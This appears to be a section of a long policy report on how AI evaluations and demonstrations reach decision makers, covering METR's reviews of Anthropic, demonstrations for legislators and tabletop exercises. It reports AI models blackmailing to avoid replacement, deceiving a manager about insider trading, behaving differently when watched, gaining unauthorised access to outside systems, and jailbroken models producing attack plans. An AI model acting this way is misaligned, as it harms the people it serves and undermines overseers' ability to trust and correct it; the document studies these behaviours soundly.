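People can therefore quote the same review accurately and draw opposite lessons from it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". An executive deciding whether to keep using the current models could reasonably act on the finding that risk is low, but a director deciding whether to rely on the same process for a much stronger model should pay more attention to the questions about methodology. Apollo Research's advice not to deploy an early Claude Opus 4 left much less room for choice. METR's verdict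 is a better guide to the evidence, but an evaluator who gives a similar one should also state how capable a model would have to be before they would no longer agree that the risk is low.

METR had raised a similar objection in May, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) issued both an original and an updated review because Anthropic was revising the text. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviews may have prompted some of these revisions, but the order of events alone does not prove it. It also does not explain why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, because by then the company had newer models and several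 real incidents to consider as well.

### The incident Anthropic had missed

Those incidents are the clearest evidence that METR's involvement changed something at Anthropic. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts.

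In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that this search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

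Anthropic's account is credible because the company had little to gain from admitting that its first search was incomplete. Its staff found the fourth incident in August because they had to prepare evidence for an outside reviewer, though they might eventually have found it anyway. The discovery led to a search more than 3,000 times as large as the first. An evaluator can therefore change what a company does before writing its report.

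### More access and more redaction

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions, and METR reports that the company's comments did not change any of its conclusions. In November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had shared extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but the report discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

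| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May | Internal models and private information | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Some details; METR flagged only highly relevant cuts |
| OpenAI investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Redact anything non-public except the basic scope and terms | Much raw reasoning, some figures, details of one model |
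| Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | A private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact anything non-public | Most of the key evidence |

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, when an evaluator has better access, more of its evidence is likely to be secret, and the public has to rely more on the evaluator's word.

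METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot see that evidence to interpret it themselves.

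### How independent METR is

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had begun to receive company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

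Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that such an arrangement could not work because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research center where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

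The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The evidence on bias is mixed. METR does not take payment for these assessments, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the August investigation. It has also repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments in public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Friendship could still influence how strongly METR words a criticism or whether it contests a redaction, and METR has admitted that its working relationships affect such choices.

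### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

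The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR. Korbak said that "talking to METR" was the job and that OpenAI had given no further details.

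On October 9, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company did not explain what the researchers had done. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company invited. Outsiders who don't know what the researchers shared can't tell whether OpenAI fired them for a serious leak or for a conversation it found inconvenient.

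The three feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. There is no public measure of the effect on staff, but the worry is reasonable. During the August investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how OpenAI had put together the data. METR found many of them forthcoming. If such people start to fear being fired for candid answers, METR could learn much less even with the same formal access.

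### Auditors by the end of the year

The US government has since asked companies to make outside checks a regular practice. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Four of the six companies had taken part in METR's May report.

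Little is publicly known about how independent these auditors will have to be. The companies will hire them and, unless the rules prevent it, could replace an auditor who is too critical. It is also unclear whether the findings will go to a company's management, its board, the government or the public. If an auditor reports only to management, the findings would give no one else a reason to act, even though the auditor could see more than METR ever has.

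METR's agreements suggest terms the contracts should settle, such as whether a company can narrow the questions or block a report, and whether the auditor may disclose that the company did so. The companies may have to settle these terms quickly, because the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

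## Live demonstrations for officials and legislators

In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could help people make dangerous viruses. He brought a dozen test tubes whose contents could have started a pandemic if somebody had assembled them correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

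Readers can study a report from an outside evaluator such as METR for months, whereas the officials Casagrande briefed had one meeting and a box to look at. The chatbot was used before the meeting, so this was not strictly a live demonstration of AI, but the officials still saw a danger instead of reading about one. Since then, researchers and campaigners have let members of Congress question chatbots without safeguards, cloned a legislator's voice, and shown summit delegates an AI trader that broke the rules. These demonstrations usually alarm their audiences, but it is much harder to find a decision that followed from one.

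### What the test tubes showed

Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with AI developers since February 2023, and Anthropic had hired it to red-team its models. He explained the method that December in his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions covering the whole process of making and using a biological weapon, and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. Versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes.

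The box reduced all this to something an official could grasp in seconds. It suggested that the chatbot had named real ingredients and that a person could obtain them. It could not show that a beginner would know how to assemble them, because the man who brought them was an experienced biochemist. It also could not show that a chatbot was a better guide than a search engine or library.

Casagrande acknowledged this gap in his statement. Nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much AI would help an attacker. The research organisation RAND had run a small one with Gryphon's help, asking teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Casagrande reported that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better, but not the science. RAND published its results in January 2024 and reported no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.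 Casagrande may have mentioned such doubts at the White House too, but people probably remember a box of test tubes better than the caveats.

### The executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. *How to solve AI biosecurity* places the briefing in the spring, some months earlier. One section of the order dealt entirely with biological risk. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, it required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the Pentagon to commission a study from the National Academies. Federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders. Elsewhere, the order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data than for general-purpose models.

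The timing and subject are consistent with the test tubes having influenced the order. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that the test tubes sent security officials "a powerful message", but they name no decision that resulted. No one who drafted the order appears to have publicly credited the briefing. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in an interview reported by AlterNet that the administration was "very alert" to what AI could do in biology, and pointed to the order's long section on the subject. His comments show that the administration was concerned about the danger, but not what prompted the concern.

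Other explanations are at least as good. According to CSET, biosecurity experts had been recommending compulsory DNA screening for nearly two decades, and the health department had issued voluntary guidelines in 2010 and updated them in 2023. The order on AI gave these experts an opportunity to get an existing proposal adopted. The warning also reached Washington by other routes. Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI might soon help far more people carry out biological attacks, and CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) describes similar alarms from the heads of other leading AI companies.

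The order would therefore probably have had a section on biology even if Casagrande had not brought his box. The most the evidence supports is that the briefing may have led some officials to take an old proposal more seriously, which would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense.

The order's main tool, a condition on federal research money, was also a poor match for what the officials had seen. The box suggested that one determined person could gather the ingredients of a pandemic, but CSET pointed out that the condition does not affect a lone attacker who receives no such money. Screening every buyer would require a new law.

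President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later order kept the funding condition in another form by calling for an updated screening framework by August 1, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) that the administration had still not produced one a year after that deadline. A White House official said the administration considered the old policy inadequate and was strengthening it.

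Many of the people had left too. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. After Trump returned, at times nobody there worked on it exclusively, three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Turnover is a problem for any finding delivered in person, because officials who leave take their memory of the demonstration with them, while a written report stays in the files. By August 2026, OpenAI was giving a new round of briefings on biological risk to the White House and half a dozen agencies.

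### Simulated lies and blackmail

Some demonstrations show what a model might do on its own. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented a simulation by Apollo Research, the evaluator that later advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader at a fictional firm that was under pressure to make money. It received a tip about a coming merger, bought shares although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason for the trade from its manager. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the experiment.

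The delegates came from governments, AI companies and research groups, and had unusual power to act. But the simulation cannot explain the summit's best-known results, because the British prime minister had announced a national AI Safety Institute the week before and officials had negotiated the joint declaration in advance. Apollo's work may still have shown delegates that a model could deceive the people it worked for without being told to.

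Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which a model threatens to reveal an affair to avoid being replaced, reached its audience mostly through a publication and the press. After testing Claude Opus 4 this way, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version, Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. An Anthropic employee later said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the problem. CivAI, a nonprofit that builds AI demonstrations, now has a version that lets anyone watch leading models reason about blackmail and carry it out.

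The remark shows that Anthropic chose the scenario partly for its effect on an audience, though this does not make the results false. No policymaker appears to have publicly attributed a decision to the experiment.

### Demonstrations for legislators

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, held an exhibition in a House office building on February 24, 2025. Research teams from 14 universities took part, and visitors included Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025). Visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. An exhibit from MIT AI Alignment had AI-generated voices that could hold phone conversations with businesses and government offices. The organisers were confident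 the event would help motivate Congress to pass a law, but there is no public sign that it changed a vote or led to a bill.

CivAI's founders, two software engineers, tell legislators what AI can do and deliberately leave the policy to them. At a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, they used clones of California Assembly member Josh Lowenthal's voice and image, with his permission. Lowenthal called the clones "strikingly accurate" and said the presentation was a wake-up call, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. The founders have also presented to federal standards staff, a group of state legislators and law enforcement officials. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to government and civil society.

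The clearest follow-up came from Arizona. After seeing CivAI's tool, Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for the secretary of state's office, gave the demonstration to election officials in all 15 counties and to several other states' offices. This spread the warning, but Pluribus News does not report whether any county changed its procedures.

CivAI later built an app in which popular models appeared to give detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI showed the app privately to officials in Washington, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. An official without training in biology could see that the models had answered but could not tell whether the answers would work.

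The largest sessions of this kind have been in Congress. On April 22, 2026, researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security, let House members question models that had no working safeguards. In a prepared test, a normal model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while a model without safeguards gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The committee reposted Politico's account as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

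Politico described the briefing as open to all House members, but NCITE (2026) describes it as a session for the committee's 33 members. NCITE returned on September 1 with seven laptop stations for legislators, their staff and other federal employees. After receiving an attack plan, one staffer asked the chatbot whether to go ahead, and it replied, "Yes, you should." Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the university, had not known that such models existed.

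The members' best-documented response to the April session was to ask for another one. Garbarino was also holding private meetings with AI executives and talking to Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced a bill for a federal AI framework within days of the session, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The session is unlikely to have caused the bill, since Obernolte's staff could hardly have written it in a few days. The committee also heard from several sources that spring, including Anthropic, which gave it a live demonstration of Mythos in May, according to Government Executive (2026). If the committee later writes a law on the subject, it will be hard to tell which session influenced it.

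Legislators' comments to reporters after a demonstration are also weak evidence. Members called the April session "really scary" and "extraordinary", but politicians have little reason to criticize a briefing they attended. Representative Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about how to make a nuclear bomb, but only an expert could have judged whether the answer was any good.

### What research on vividness has found

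People who give live demonstrations assume that audiences notice what they see more than what they read. Psychologists have tested similar ideas for decades, with weaker results than most people expect. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed laboratory studies and found little evidence that colorful language, pictures or video made a message more persuasive. The main exception was that case histories often influenced people more than statistics did.

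*Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, reports the best-known experiment on single stories. They paid people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to give some of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. If this applied to AI, adding statistics to a demonstration would make it much less persuasive.

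But later work suggests the effect is small. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, so having a single identified victim explained about 0.25 percent of the variation in people's responses. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, they found no effect.

Stories may matter more when the subject is frightening. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) pooled dozens of experiments and found that statistics were generally more persuasive, but that anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe or could affect the audience personally. A chatbot that explains to a member of Congress how to kidnap members of Congress meets both conditions, as does a fake of a legislator's own voice. Moore gave a similar reason for why CivAI's tool works: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes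 you."

A related bias is denominator neglect, in which people focus on the number of bad outcomes and give too little weight to the number of chances for one to occur. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that wording affects professionals too, when they asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. 41 percent refused after reading that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21 percent refused after reading that the patient had a 20 percent chance of doing so. The difference probably arose because "20 of every 100" made the clinicians picture violent people.

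A live demonstration encourages this bias because it shows one bad outcome, but usually not how many requests the model refused during preparation or how many of its answers were useless.

Most of this research used students or members of the public. Brownson and colleagues (2011) instead tested policymakers, giving 291 legislators, staff and executive officials in American states one of four versions of a brief on cancer screening. The versions differed in whether they emphasised data or a story and whether the figures were local. Staff thought they would be most likely to use the story version with figures for their own state, while legislators preferred the data version with state figures. The experiment measured only what people expected to do, and it didn't include a demonstration. Still, it doesn't support the idea that legislators in particular need a story.

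### What 153 novices could do with AI

The laboratory trial that Casagrande had wanted took place in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory, without an instructor, on five tasks that together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

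Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. More AI users succeeded at growing cells, 69 percent compared with 55 percent, but the gap was not quite statistically significant. The gap was significant, at 80 percent compared with 63 percent, when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session. AI users also got further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

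So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, though it was much better at ruling out very large effects. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of people would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, both far too high.

These results count against part of Casagrande's forecast. He wrote in December 2023 that, unless somebody prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough mistakes to support a complex scientific plan. In mid-2025, models still often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials. One of those models was Claude Opus 4, which had raised scores by a factor of about 2.5 in Anthropic's trial of written plans for acquiring a weapon. Improving a beginner's plan is easier than helping the beginner carry one out. Participants in both groups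 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is a limited guide to policy at the end of 2026. Companies have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

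### Two different questions

A single alarming output and an uplift trial can both be accurate and still seem to conflict.

| Question | One alarming output | An uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model produce such an answer? | Yes, and one example is enough | Only incidentally |
| How often does it do so? | Unknown without a count of attempts | Depends on what participants happen to ask |
| Is the answer correct? | Unknown unless an expert checks | Participants find out by trying it |
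| Does it help more than a search engine? | Unknown | Yes or no, on average |
| Could a rare, gifted attacker use it? | Perhaps | Poor evidence, since few participants will be like that |

Gryphon's tests show how large the gap can be. Suppose a model answers correctly three times in ten, and a project takes five steps. An expert who can recognise the right answer among ten will nearly always get through. A beginner who follows the first answer each time gets all five right with a probability of:

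> 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

That is about one chance in 400. A real beginner would learn from some failures and try again, so the true figure would be higher, but the expert would still have a large advantage. Casagrande's specialists picked out the accurate answers, which many attackers could not do for themselves.

A demonstration is the better evidence against a claim that something never happens. If a company tells a senator that its safeguards prevent a chatbot from discussing anthrax, one transcript can disprove the claim without a trial. NCITE's sessions had a similar effect. Sam Hunter, who helps lead the research, told NCITE that representatives were generally surprised that such models exist and are so easy to obtain. But a demonstration without a comparison doesn't show officials how much more likely an attack has become.

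The trial can also mislead officials who read only its main result and conclude that AI is harmless in the hands of beginners. Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that models could give dangerous answers by 2023, but that two years later those answers had not yet made an ordinary beginner much better at the laboratory work.

### ControlAI's briefings without a machine

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, relies mainly on conversation. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its adviser Leticia García Martínez, describes 140 introductory meetings held up to February 2026. Fourteen were with staff only, and the rest were directly with members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. García Martínez often shows lawmakers a list of the scientists and company heads who signed a 2023 warning about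 extinction, instead of a chatbot, and they scan it for names they know.

ControlAI counts a briefing as a success if the politician publicly supports its statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez warned that politicians are usually too polite to say a meeting wasted their time, so she looks at their actions instead. When she wrote the post, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed the statement.

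lgonza and a co-author later compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures after 16 months, with about three people working on it, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. The authors judged it among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found. They are not fully independent, because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

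The comparison is also less favorable to ControlAI among members of the House of Commons. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, or about three a month. By lgonza's figures, the climate campaign Zero Hour gained MPs at the same rate over five and a half years, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, gained about seven a month. Politicians already knew both of those causes well, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for such an unfamiliar cause.

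The campaign had not produced a law, but two debates in the House of Lords followed it. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. The House had not considered it when lgonza wrote. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group's work also led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI did not use live demonstrations, yet these visible effects are larger than any documented for the American demonstrations.

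One reason may be that ControlAI asks lawmakers to do something. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Many demonstrations also leave their audience aware of a problem but unsure how to respond. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier. Still, lawmakers were not randomly assigned to meet ControlAI, so those who accepted an invitation may already have been worried. García Martínez also acknowledges that deepfake scandals and the speed of AI progress were changing minds as well.

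### Are the demonstrations staged?

Critics object that such demonstrations are theater, because the organisers choose the model, the scenario and the moment, and the audience sees only what worked. This is partly true of nearly every case. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC in 2023 that his team had to search for a while before finding the insider-trading scenario. At the 2025 exhibition in Congress, another MIT team showed a hospital chatbot that followed cost-cutting orders only when it detected signs that its programmers were watching. The team had carefully tuned the instructions so that it would do this every time. Anthropic's scenario left its model almost no alternative to blackmail. NCITE concealed the names of the models it used, which is sensible for security but stops others from checking the results.

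A staged result can still be useful. Engineers stage crash tests, but they also report the speed, repeat the test and treat every car alike. Anthropic did some of this in the blackmail study, running each scenario many times and publishing rates for every model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested, so it was apparently not just acting out a story that it recognised as fiction.

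The demonstrators mainly reply that hardly anyone reads written reports. Most decision makers don't have time for reports of more than 100 pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking*. British MPs have a handful of staff, mostly busy with constituents' problems, and García Martínez found that few knew much about AI. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told NCITE that typing an attack plan into a chatbot and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

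This is a good argument for getting an official's attention, but not for leaving out the figures. A demonstrator can also hand over a single page with the number of attempts, an expert's verdict on the answers, and the result of the same request on an ordinary search engine. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiment suggests that the figures might weaken the demonstration's effect, though the failed replication makes this doubtful. If a demonstration loses its effect once the audience learns how often the behavior occurs, it was probably misleading.

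NCITE could have tested Allende's belief in September, when it set out to reach all of Congress. It could have invited a random half of the 435 House offices that month and sent the other half a written summary, then invited them some months later. If 20 percent of the offices with an invitation and 10 percent of those with only the summary had then sponsored a relevant bill or questioned an agency, the comparison would have had about an 83 percent chance of detecting the difference.

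## Workshops, tabletop exercises and public red-team events

Tabletop exercises present officials with alarming scenarios, usually fictional, and make them decide how to respond. A demonstration doesn't require this, so a legislator who has watched a chatbot plan an attack may still have no idea what to do about it. In public red-team events, dozens or even thousands of volunteers try to make AI systems misbehave, so the participants produce findings instead of receiving them. Both formats take more time than a briefing, and the results matter little unless somebody writes them up for an organisation that can act. One US agency published a guide based on its exercises in January 2025, but the report on a red-team event backed by another agency was never published.

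### How an exercise runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparing. They play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

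In the first turn, players receive invented intelligence reports about a huge cyberattack on drones, robots, self-driving cars, and water and power systems. In the scenario, the attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. An expert briefs the players and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of their goals, options and the likely consequences, and the players agree on advice for the president.

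The second turn is set a week later. Players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have since spread around the world and begun taking over factories. After another briefing and more discussion, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

In the first turn, players had to choose a response to an AI-enabled attack without knowing who or what was behind it. They thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they concluded that the government needs a fast way to identify the source of such attacks. They could have read this in a report, but a report would not have made them choose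 a plan under that uncertainty.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later sort the notes into questions the players struggled with, capabilities they wanted and plans they lacked. The analysts also include capabilities that the discussion only implied, so the published results are partly their interpretation.

Other exercises are more competitive. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their moves secret. All the moves take effect at once, and the facilitator decides what happens. This gives players a reason to deceive one another, which RAND's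 committee members don't have.

### Where test findings enter

Organisers can build a test finding into an exercise's scenario, or an expert can raise it in the briefing. RAND Europe, the UK's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, based a set of exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals launched cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had helped fund. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

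Players in such an exercise can ask the expert how certain the facts are, and they can reject every option they are given. But they cannot rerun a test, and the organisers who wrote the scenario also supply the answers to their questions. A player can object that no model could do what FlowGPT does, but the crisis continues regardless. The objection may help the next group, since RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs.

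Organisers could make their assumptions easier to challenge by handing out a page listing the evidence for each one. For an AI-enabled attack on a company, they could cite AISI's simulation, which Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed, and add that the simulated company had no defenders. Players could then tell what testers have observed from what the scenario's writers have imagined. The evidence also changes over time. A scenario in which agents attack on their own initiative was more speculative in spring 2025 than after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though nothing like a worldwide takeover of factories has happened.

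The European officials were also short of evidence within the scenario, because their fictional governments could not test FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's possibly biased account of the risks. They concluded that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. This conclusion is sensible, but AISI, which exists to provide that capacity, had helped develop the exercise.

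### What organisations did afterwards

The clearest result of an AI tabletop exercise is a playbook from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On June 13, 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours, MeriTalk reported. They rehearsed their response to a security incident involving AI. CISA explains in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that it wanted to find out what information companies and agencies should share in such an incident, and how. It ran a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to refine the playbook, according to Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*. CISA (2025) released the finished playbook on January 14.

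CISA had already decided to write a playbook before the exercises, so they did not cause that decision. Friedman (2024), in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, reported the day after the first exercise that CISA expected to release it by the end of the year. The exercises probably did influence the playbook's contents, since that was their purpose and the second one let companies try out the plan. Cisco, which took part, thought this made the playbook more practical, but it sells security products and has reason to speak well of a project it contributed to. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell which passages changed.

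CISA had two advantages that most organisers lack. It ran the exercises and wrote the playbook, so it did not have to persuade another organisation to use the lessons. It also had a place to put them, much like the cities that were already sending the letters they tested. The playbook may still not have changed how anyone handles an incident. Sharing information under it is voluntary, and CISA said only that the procedures could help "if adopted".

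RAND's exercises on biology have a weaker link to government action. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and starts a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. No agency appears to have publicly attributed a decision to the exercises.

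That recommendation is only loosely connected to AI. Early warning also helps against natural outbreaks, so it would be worth having even if an uplift trial showed that AI gives attackers no help. The participants also discussed whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and test findings matter much more to that question.

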